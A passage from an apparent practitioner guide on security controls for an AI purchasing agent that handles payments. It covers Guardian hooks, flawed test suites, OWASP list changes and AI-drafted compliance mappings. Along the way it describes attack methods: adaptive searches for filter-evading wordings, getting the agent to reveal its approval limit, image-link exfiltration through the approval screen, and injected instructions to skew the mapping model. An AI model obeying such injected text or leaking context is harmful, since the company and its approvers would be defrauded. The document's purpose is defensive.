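All these bounds assume that future attacks resemble the test attacks, but an adaptive attacker deliberately looks for ones that don't. Suppose 1% of all possible wordings would get a malicious email past the filter. A test of 100 random wordings has a 37% chance of including none of them. An attacker who tries 300 has a 95% chance of finding at least one and can then keep using it, which raises the success rate the company faces from 1% to nearly 100%. This is why the defences that Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked looked so much better in the papers that introduced them.

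Software enforces a payment limit by comparing numbers, so the wording of a request makes little difference. Sending the same €6,000 request 100 times shows little more than sending it once. An attacker would look for a way around the limit, so the tester should try amounts just above and below each limit, simultaneous requests, and every tool that can release money.

The company should also give a skilled outsider the written rule and several days to try to get around it. If the outsider fails, the report should describe what they knew, what they tried and how long they spent; a percentage would add little to that description.

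### Passing tests that hide a broken control

The Agent Control Standard (ACS) is meant to give companies a common place to attach controls like these. According to TechIntelPro's *Agent Control Standard Launches Open Framework for AI Governance*, it started in May 2026, and its coordinators included staff of the security vendor Zenity. OWASP (2026) announced it in September as part of its generative AI project. Microsoft also uses "ACS" for its separate Agent Control Specification, so a supplier that claims to support "ACS" should specify which one.

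OWASP's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* describes a standard way for agent platforms to provide hooks, which are points where other software can intervene. Before a tool call, the platform sends a description of the call to a separate program called a Guardian. In the text that contributors proposed in May, the Guardian can respond with "allow", "deny", "modify", "ask" or "defer". "Ask" would be the natural response for a payment that needs approval.

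The standard's development has already shown that faulty software can pass its tests. In June, a contributor proposed software that connects three agent frameworks (Claude Code, Cursor and NVIDIA's Agent Toolkit) to a Guardian. All 40 automated tests passed, but in the public discussion of *Add adapters/ with Claude Code, Cursor, and NAT reference implementations* (bar-capsule, 2026), a reviewer found that the messages broke the standard's format. The tests had missed this because the sample Guardian contained the same mistake. Two of the three connections also treated an answer they didn't recognise as permission to proceed, and some tests were skipped when a software package was missing, which still looked like a pass.

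After repairs, a run with a live model exposed more faults. One connection left the command out of its message, so the Guardian allowed a destructive command it hadn't received. By late June, bar-capsule reported fixes for these faults and 207 passing tests, though the proposal was still open.

These tests covered mainly file and command-line actions, so they provide little evidence about payments. They do suggest that the purchasing company should test with the live agent and the whole path to the bank, and count skipped tests as incomplete. The company should also check what happens when the Guardian doesn't respond. According to bar-capsule, the standard's default is to let the action proceed and record this. For payments, the company should change that default to refusal, and keep the hold in the payment system even if it uses a Guardian.

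### Using the same records for several sources

The company can use one set of approval records to help show that it follows several sources. Trent (2026), in *Operationalizing the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, points out that the joint guidance reinforces themes in OWASP's list, including human oversight. But most sources also call for some detail that the others don't.

| Source | Records it can share | Additional evidence |
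|---|---|---|
| OWASP ASI02 and ASI09 | Settings, payment sample, adversarial test | A copy of the approval screen, with a preview and a summary that the model didn't write |
| Australian Signals Directorate and partners | Written rule, settings, payment sample | Proof that the agent can't change which actions need approval |
| CIS agents guide | Written rule, settings, payment sample | A check against the guide's full wording |
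| NIST AC-3(2) | Settings, payment sample | The list of actions that need two people, and two different approvers for each |
| ISO/IEC 27001 A.5.3 | Approver list from the settings | A check that no one can both add a supplier and approve its payments |
| The bank's terms | Settings | Both approvals for every payment above €50,000 |
| AIUC-1 D003 and D004, if added | Settings, logs, adversarial test | Tests by outside experts at least every three months |

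The size of a sample has to suit the question, as the bank's requirement shows. About 40 of the 720 payments would be above €50,000, and a random sample of 100 would contain only five or six of them. The reviewer can instead check all 40 in an afternoon.

The same records provide part of the evidence for other rows. They can show that the agent used its own account, which is half of what control 2 requires. For control 11, they show that the payment system kept a log, but the tester still has to try to change an entry from the agent's account.

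Each record should identify the period, the system version and the list from which the reviewer drew the sample. Without these, an auditor with a slightly different question will probably ask the company to collect the evidence again.

### What certification assessors examine

A company could have good operating evidence for all twelve controls and still fail an audit against ISO/IEC 42001 or AIUC-1. According to Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, AIUC-1 certifies the agent itself, while ISO/IEC 42001 certifies the management system around it.

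An ISO/IEC 42001 assessor looks at how the organisation runs its AI work, and will want to see an AI policy backed by management, a defined scope, risk and impact assessments, internal audits, management reviews, and corrective action after problems. The matrix cites only three of the standard's controls and has no rows for most of these. If a test finds that the approval rule was off for a week, fixing the setting satisfies control 9, but the assessor will also ask who investigated the cause and whether anyone checked that the fix lasted.

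Koch notes that an organisation can satisfy a governance framework while its agent lacks meaningful controls at runtime, and that records from a running agent can't establish compliance by themselves.

The audit firm Schellman says the AIUC-1 process starts with choosing which agents to assess, usually those with the most autonomy, the most sensitive data or the worst consequences if they fail. AIUC then helps the company look for gaps in its policies, technical documentation, safeguards and testing procedures. The process typically takes four to eight weeks. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* describes an audit of governance, policies, processes and operational controls, which the scheme combines with adversarial testing. Both firms sell these audits, so their accounts are more reliable on the procedure than on its value.

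AIUC-1 also covers safety, reliability and effects on society, while the twelve controls cover only security. An agent that invents delivery dates could pass every test in the matrix and still fall short in an AIUC-1 audit. The company's test records would save time in that audit, but they couldn't replace the scheme's own tests.

If the company buys an agent with an AIUC-1 certificate, it should ask which agent and version the assessors examined. Zeltser also recommends asking for the latest quarterly retest, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

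## Updating the matrix and using AI to draft mappings

Publishers revise their documents on their own schedules, so parts of the matrix will be out of date within months. AIUC alone has released three versions of its standard this year. An outdated cell can do more harm than a blank one, because a blank cell at least prompts the reader to check the source.

### Six steps for an update

1. Watch the publishers. Once a month, one person looks for new versions of every document in the register.
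2. Compare the versions. The team puts its saved copy beside the new one and marks each passage as unchanged, renumbered, reworded, new or removed.
3. Mark the affected cells "review due". The old record stays in place until someone replaces it.
4. Review the marked cells. One person can correct a reference number, but a changed relationship needs both reviewers.
5. Record the change, with the reason, the reviewers and the date.
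6. Retest where a control has changed.

For step 1, the team should check the publisher's news and download pages as well as the page it first used. DeepStrike's *OWASP LLM Top 10 Vulnerabilities* reports that OWASP's main page for its language-model list still showed the 2025 entries in November 2026, three months after the new edition came out. Software can do some of this checking. The OWASP crosswalk led by Guilherme Junior has a program that checks OWASP's repositories, new research papers, a vulnerability database and framework pages every week and opens a task for anything it finds. For a matrix with six columns, a calendar reminder works about as well.

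The company has to repeat the test in step 6 whenever the control might behave differently, even if no document has changed. For example, it has to retest when the model's supplier releases a new version. It doesn't have to retest when NIST rewords AC-6, because the supplier database will still reject a change of bank details as it did in the last test.

The team should also keep every old version of the matrix. If an insurer asks in June which rules applied to a payment in March, the team will need the version that was in use in March.

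### Events that need an immediate review

Some events shouldn't wait for the monthly check:

- a change to a binding document, such as the bank's terms or the insurance policy
- a fraud, a near miss or a failed test
- a newly disclosed flaw in a model, MCP server or software package that the agent uses
- a new model, tool, permission or agent, or a request to raise a payment limit
- the NCSC's formal guidance, which the company's decision record names as a reason to reconsider.

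The review covers the affected rows, and the company can suspend the action concerned until the review is finished. Minor releases can usually wait. For example, the matrix cites version 8.1 of the CIS Controls, and CIS now offers an AI workbook for version 8.1.2. The team can read the release notes at the next monthly check.

### Moving from OWASP's 2025 list to its 2026 list

Suppose the purchasing company had added OWASP's Top 10 for applications built on language models to its matrix as a seventh column. OWASP (2026) dates the new edition August 3, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* gives August 4.

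OWASP's download page mentions "updated rankings, expanded threat coverage", and a contributor says in the September announcement from OWASP (2026) that Excessive Agency is now third, but neither source lists all ten categories. The 2026 order below comes from SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, and the team should confirm it in the guide itself. The third column shows the control the team had filed each entry under.

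| 2025 entry | 2026 entry | Control | Change to the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM01 Prompt Injection | LLM01 | 7 | Edition |
| LLM02 Sensitive Information Disclosure | LLM02 | 3 | Edition |
| LLM03 Supply Chain | LLM04 | 5 | Number |
| LLM04 Data and Model Poisoning | LLM05 | 5 | Number |
| LLM05 Improper Output Handling | LLM10 | 3 | Number and scope |
| LLM06 Excessive Agency | LLM03 | 3, 4, 9, 11 | Number |
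| LLM07 System Prompt Leakage | LLM08 Hidden Context Exposure | 3 | Number, name and scope |
| LLM08 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | LLM09 | 8 | Number |
| LLM09 Misinformation | LLM07 | 9 | Number |
| LLM10 Unbounded Consumption | LLM06 | 10 | Number |

All ten categories remain, as Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* notes, but one has a new name and eight have new numbers, so their old numbers now refer to other risks. A cell that cites "LLM06" for human approval used to point to advice on excessive agency, but now points to advice on resource use. Replacing "2025" with "2026" throughout the column would make eight of the ten references wrong.

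News reports aren't a safe source for the numbers either. A table in Cyber Security News numbers all seven entries from LLM04 to LLM10 differently from SC Media's list.

Most cells probably keep their meaning under a new number. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, for example, the scope of Vector and Embedding Weaknesses hasn't changed. The team still has to compare the old and new remedies in each entry, since these can change even if the category's name doesn't.

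Two entries need more work because their scope has widened. System Prompt Leakage covered a model's standing instructions, while Hidden Context Exposure covers any context that users don't normally see. In the purchasing agent, that includes memory entries and tool descriptions. SecureFlag, a security training company, advises designers to assume that attackers can discover all of this hidden context.

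The purchasing company therefore reads its agent's instructions as if a supplier could see them, and finds that they include the €5,000 approval limit. A dishonest supplier who got the agent to repeat that figure could keep every invoice just below it. The payment system enforces the limit independently of the model, so the team deletes the figure from the instructions. The cell for control 3 remains a partial match. The team adds a "risk only" record under control 8, because the category now covers text left over from another supplier's invoice.

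Improper Output Handling now explicitly covers programs that fetch content automatically, according to Invicti. This exposes a weakness in the company's approval screen. A malicious email could lead the agent to write a summary containing an image link, with a competitor's prices hidden in the address. If the screen loads images automatically, the approver's browser sends those prices to the attacker as soon as the page opens. Control 10 doesn't prevent this, because the request comes from the approver's computer and not from the agent. The team changes the settings for control 9 and logs the change:

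> On December 4, 2026, JP updated the settings for Control 9 so that the approval screen shows plain text only, because LLM10:2026 covers automatic fetching. LM checked the change, and a retest is due before January 4.

For the retest, a tester gets the agent to write a link to an image on the tester's own server, then opens the approval screen and checks that the server receives no request. The renumbered cells need no retest.

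The new ranking doesn't change any cell, because a source's support for a control doesn't depend on where it ranks the risk. The ranking may help the team decide what to test first. OWASP still ranks the risks mainly by a community vote, but this time it compared the vote with 7,714 recorded incidents, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify, according to Invicti. Prompt injection came first despite relatively few recorded incidents. The count may be low because the incidents came from public vulnerability databases, and a company that pays a fraudulent invoice has little reason to report it to one.

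### OWASP's crosswalk as a starting point

A team starting out can save time by using a public mapping. OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (September 1, 2026) maps 51 vulnerabilities from four lists to controls in 25 frameworks. An April release mapped 41 vulnerabilities from three lists (one for language models, one for agents and one of 21 data security risks) to 20 frameworks.

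The April release would have helped the purchasing company with its CIS and ISO columns, and partly with SP 800-53, which the release covered indirectly through FedRAMP and a NIST guide for industrial systems. It couldn't have helped with the joint guidance or NSA's MCP sheet, because both came out in May.

In that release, each vulnerability has its own file in JSON, a text format that stores information in named fields. A schema defines the fields, so software can detect when a file is missing one. A user can look up a risk and get the controls recorded for it, or export a report as a spreadsheet or an OSCAL file. The OSCAL file uses version 1.1.2, which predates the OSCAL mapping format, so it is unlikely to include that format's relationship values.

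The crosswalk links a risk to the controls that address it, while the matrix links a passage to a common control. For instance, OWASP's ASI03 covers both identity and privileges, so an ISO control that the crosswalk lists under ASI03 could belong under control 2, control 3 or both, and someone has to read the ISO text to decide.

The references need checking too. The April release's introduction describes each file of agent mappings in a line, and four of those lines are easy to compare with the frameworks they cite:

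- For the EU AI Act, it cites Article 14 on human oversight. This is correct.
- For ISO/IEC 42001, it cites A.5.2 on impact assessment. This is also correct.
- For NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, it anchors policy on agents' autonomy in GOVERN 1.7. That item is about retiring AI systems safely. GOVERN 3.2, on human oversight and responsibilities, fits better.
- For the ENISA framework, it mentions alignment with Articles 14, 15 and 52 of the EU AI Act. Article 52 dealt with transparency in the 2021 proposal, but in the final law that subject is in Article 50. The reference probably comes from the draft.

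Four lines are too few to estimate an error rate, and the files behind them may be more precise. But both doubtful references point to real provisions, so a program that only checked whether each provision number existed would accept them.

Before copying anything, the team should record which release it is using. The April release gives the number of frameworks as 17, 20 or 23 in different places. OWASP's *GenAI Data Security Initiative*, the project's June description, gives 21, adding the IT governance framework COBIT but omitting the EU AI Act and AIUC-1. The April files number the language-model list as in its 2025 edition, where "LLM06" is excessive agency.

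Some of the April content is also out of date. It includes a checklist for complying with the EU AI Act by August 2026, but according to The National Law Review (July 2026), an amendment has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

OWASP accepts reports of incorrect mappings and invented references, aims to fix confirmed problems within 30 days, and announces corrections in the project's changelog. A company that copies mappings should therefore add the changelog to its monthly check.

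The crosswalk's website also offers to score a company's coverage in 60 seconds. The user selects the frameworks the company follows, and the site shows the gaps. The score is based on source support, since selecting ISO/IEC 27001 doesn't show that any control works. The site's highest label, "Tool-Validated", requires uploaded evidence for at least 20 of the 41 vulnerabilities, so it can still rely on ticked boxes for the other 21.

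### How accurate AI-drafted mappings are

Finding passages and comparing them with controls takes most of the time needed to build a matrix, and a language model can do a first pass in minutes. There is little published evidence on how often an expert would agree with the result. Four works from 2025 and 2026 cover related tasks, but none directly tests mappings between two control documents.

*Towards the Development of an LLM-Based Methodology for Automated Security Profiling* (2026) tested how well models choose and adapt security controls under Ukrainian regulations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 performed best, matching expert judgement in 75% of decisions, and 15% of the controls it generated needed only minor edits. ChatGPT Thinking 5.4 often asked for clarification, and Gemini 3.1 Pro analysed the controls in batches of 9 to 11 without producing a full report. Better input was associated with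 more reliable results.

The purchasing company's matrix has 108 cells when split into single requirements. If a model again agreed with an expert on 75% of them, 27 would differ. This is only a rough estimate. Newer models should do better, but the 75% isn't corrected for chance agreement.

*ReCon* (2026) is closer to mapping because it tests compliance gap analysis, which checks documents against a set of requirements. It compares eight open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with a consensus of human experts. The researchers ran the models on ordinary processors and varied the method of searching for relevant text. Agreement with the experts depended on the combination of model and search method, and was lower with lighter models than with larger ones such as Granite 4.1 8B. The researchers used one fixed threshold to decide whether a document conformed, and recommend testing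 other ways of setting it.

The other two works are less directly relevant. *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (2026) compares how five models (Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, ChatGPT 5, Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek V3.1) and cybersecurity professionals rate risks in scenarios based on the CIS Controls. A model could rate a risk well and still misjudge whether a passage recommends a safeguard. *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (2025), a survey, covers systems that produce mappings, mostly from known software flaws to ATT&CK techniques. It compares them by F1, a score that accounts for both incorrect and missed mappings.

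F1 is worth understanding because the two errors need different remedies. Suppose the six sources contain 200 passages that support one of the twelve controls. A model proposes 220 mappings, and 180 are right:

precision = 180 / 220 ≈ 0.82

recall = 180 / 200 = 0.90

F1 = 2 × 0.82 × 0.90 / (0.82 + 0.90) ≈ 0.86

A careful reviewer who checks every proposal will remove the 40 wrong ones but won't find the 20 passages the model missed, because they aren't on the list.

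### A workflow in which a person decides

The purchasing company can let a model draft mappings in this way:

1. The team gives the model one part of a source, the twelve controls and the definitions of the match levels. It allows "nothing found" as an answer.
2. For each proposal, the model returns the exact passage, its location, the control, a match level and what the passage leaves out.
3. Ordinary software searches for the passage in the team's saved copy and rejects the proposal if the words aren't there.
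4. A reviewer reads the passage with the text around it and chooses a match level before seeing the model's. The reviewer then accepts, changes or rejects the proposal and writes the reason.
5. A second person reads a sample of the source without the model's list, looking for passages it missed.
6. The record names the reviewer, the model and its version.

Step 3 catches invented quotations, but not real ones that the model has misunderstood. For example, a sentence quoted from a scenario would pass even if the source never recommends what the scenario describes.

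The Secure Controls Framework (2025), a catalogue of security and privacy controls, already has a good format for draft mappings. Its mapping of NIST's generative AI profile shows NIST's text beside the framework's own control, along with the type of rationale, the relationship and an optional strength score, so a reader can disagree with an entry without opening either document.

The team should try the workflow first on text it has already mapped by hand. The 2025 entry on excessive agency from OWASP would do. Here are three proposals a model might make:

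| Passage | Model's proposal | Reviewer's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Enforce "the complete mediation principle" for requests to downstream systems | Control 3, partial | Accept. It covers every request but doesn't mention the current task. |
| "a user approval routine" for an app that posts on social media | Control 9, close | Change to partial. It is an example about one kind of action. |
| Use security testing tools "in development pipelines" | Control 12, partial | Reject. This tests software before release and doesn't monitor a running agent. |

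The third passage isn't useless. It belongs in the evidence field, where the team records advice on testing.

If most of the AI's proposed mappings are right, reviewers may start accepting them without reading. The team can check for this by mixing in a few wrong ones, much like the false requests used to test payment approvers. Close matches deserve the most attention, because people are likely to cite them as proof that a source recommends a control.

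The model that drafts mappings reads outside documents, so it is exposed to prompt injection too. A web page could contain hidden instructions to rate every passage as close. The model therefore shouldn't have permission to edit the matrix, and its proposals should stay in a separate sheet until a reviewer accepts them. The team also needs to check that each source's licence allows sending its text to a model provider. ISO's restrictions on copying may rule that out, in which case someone has to map the ISO column by hand.
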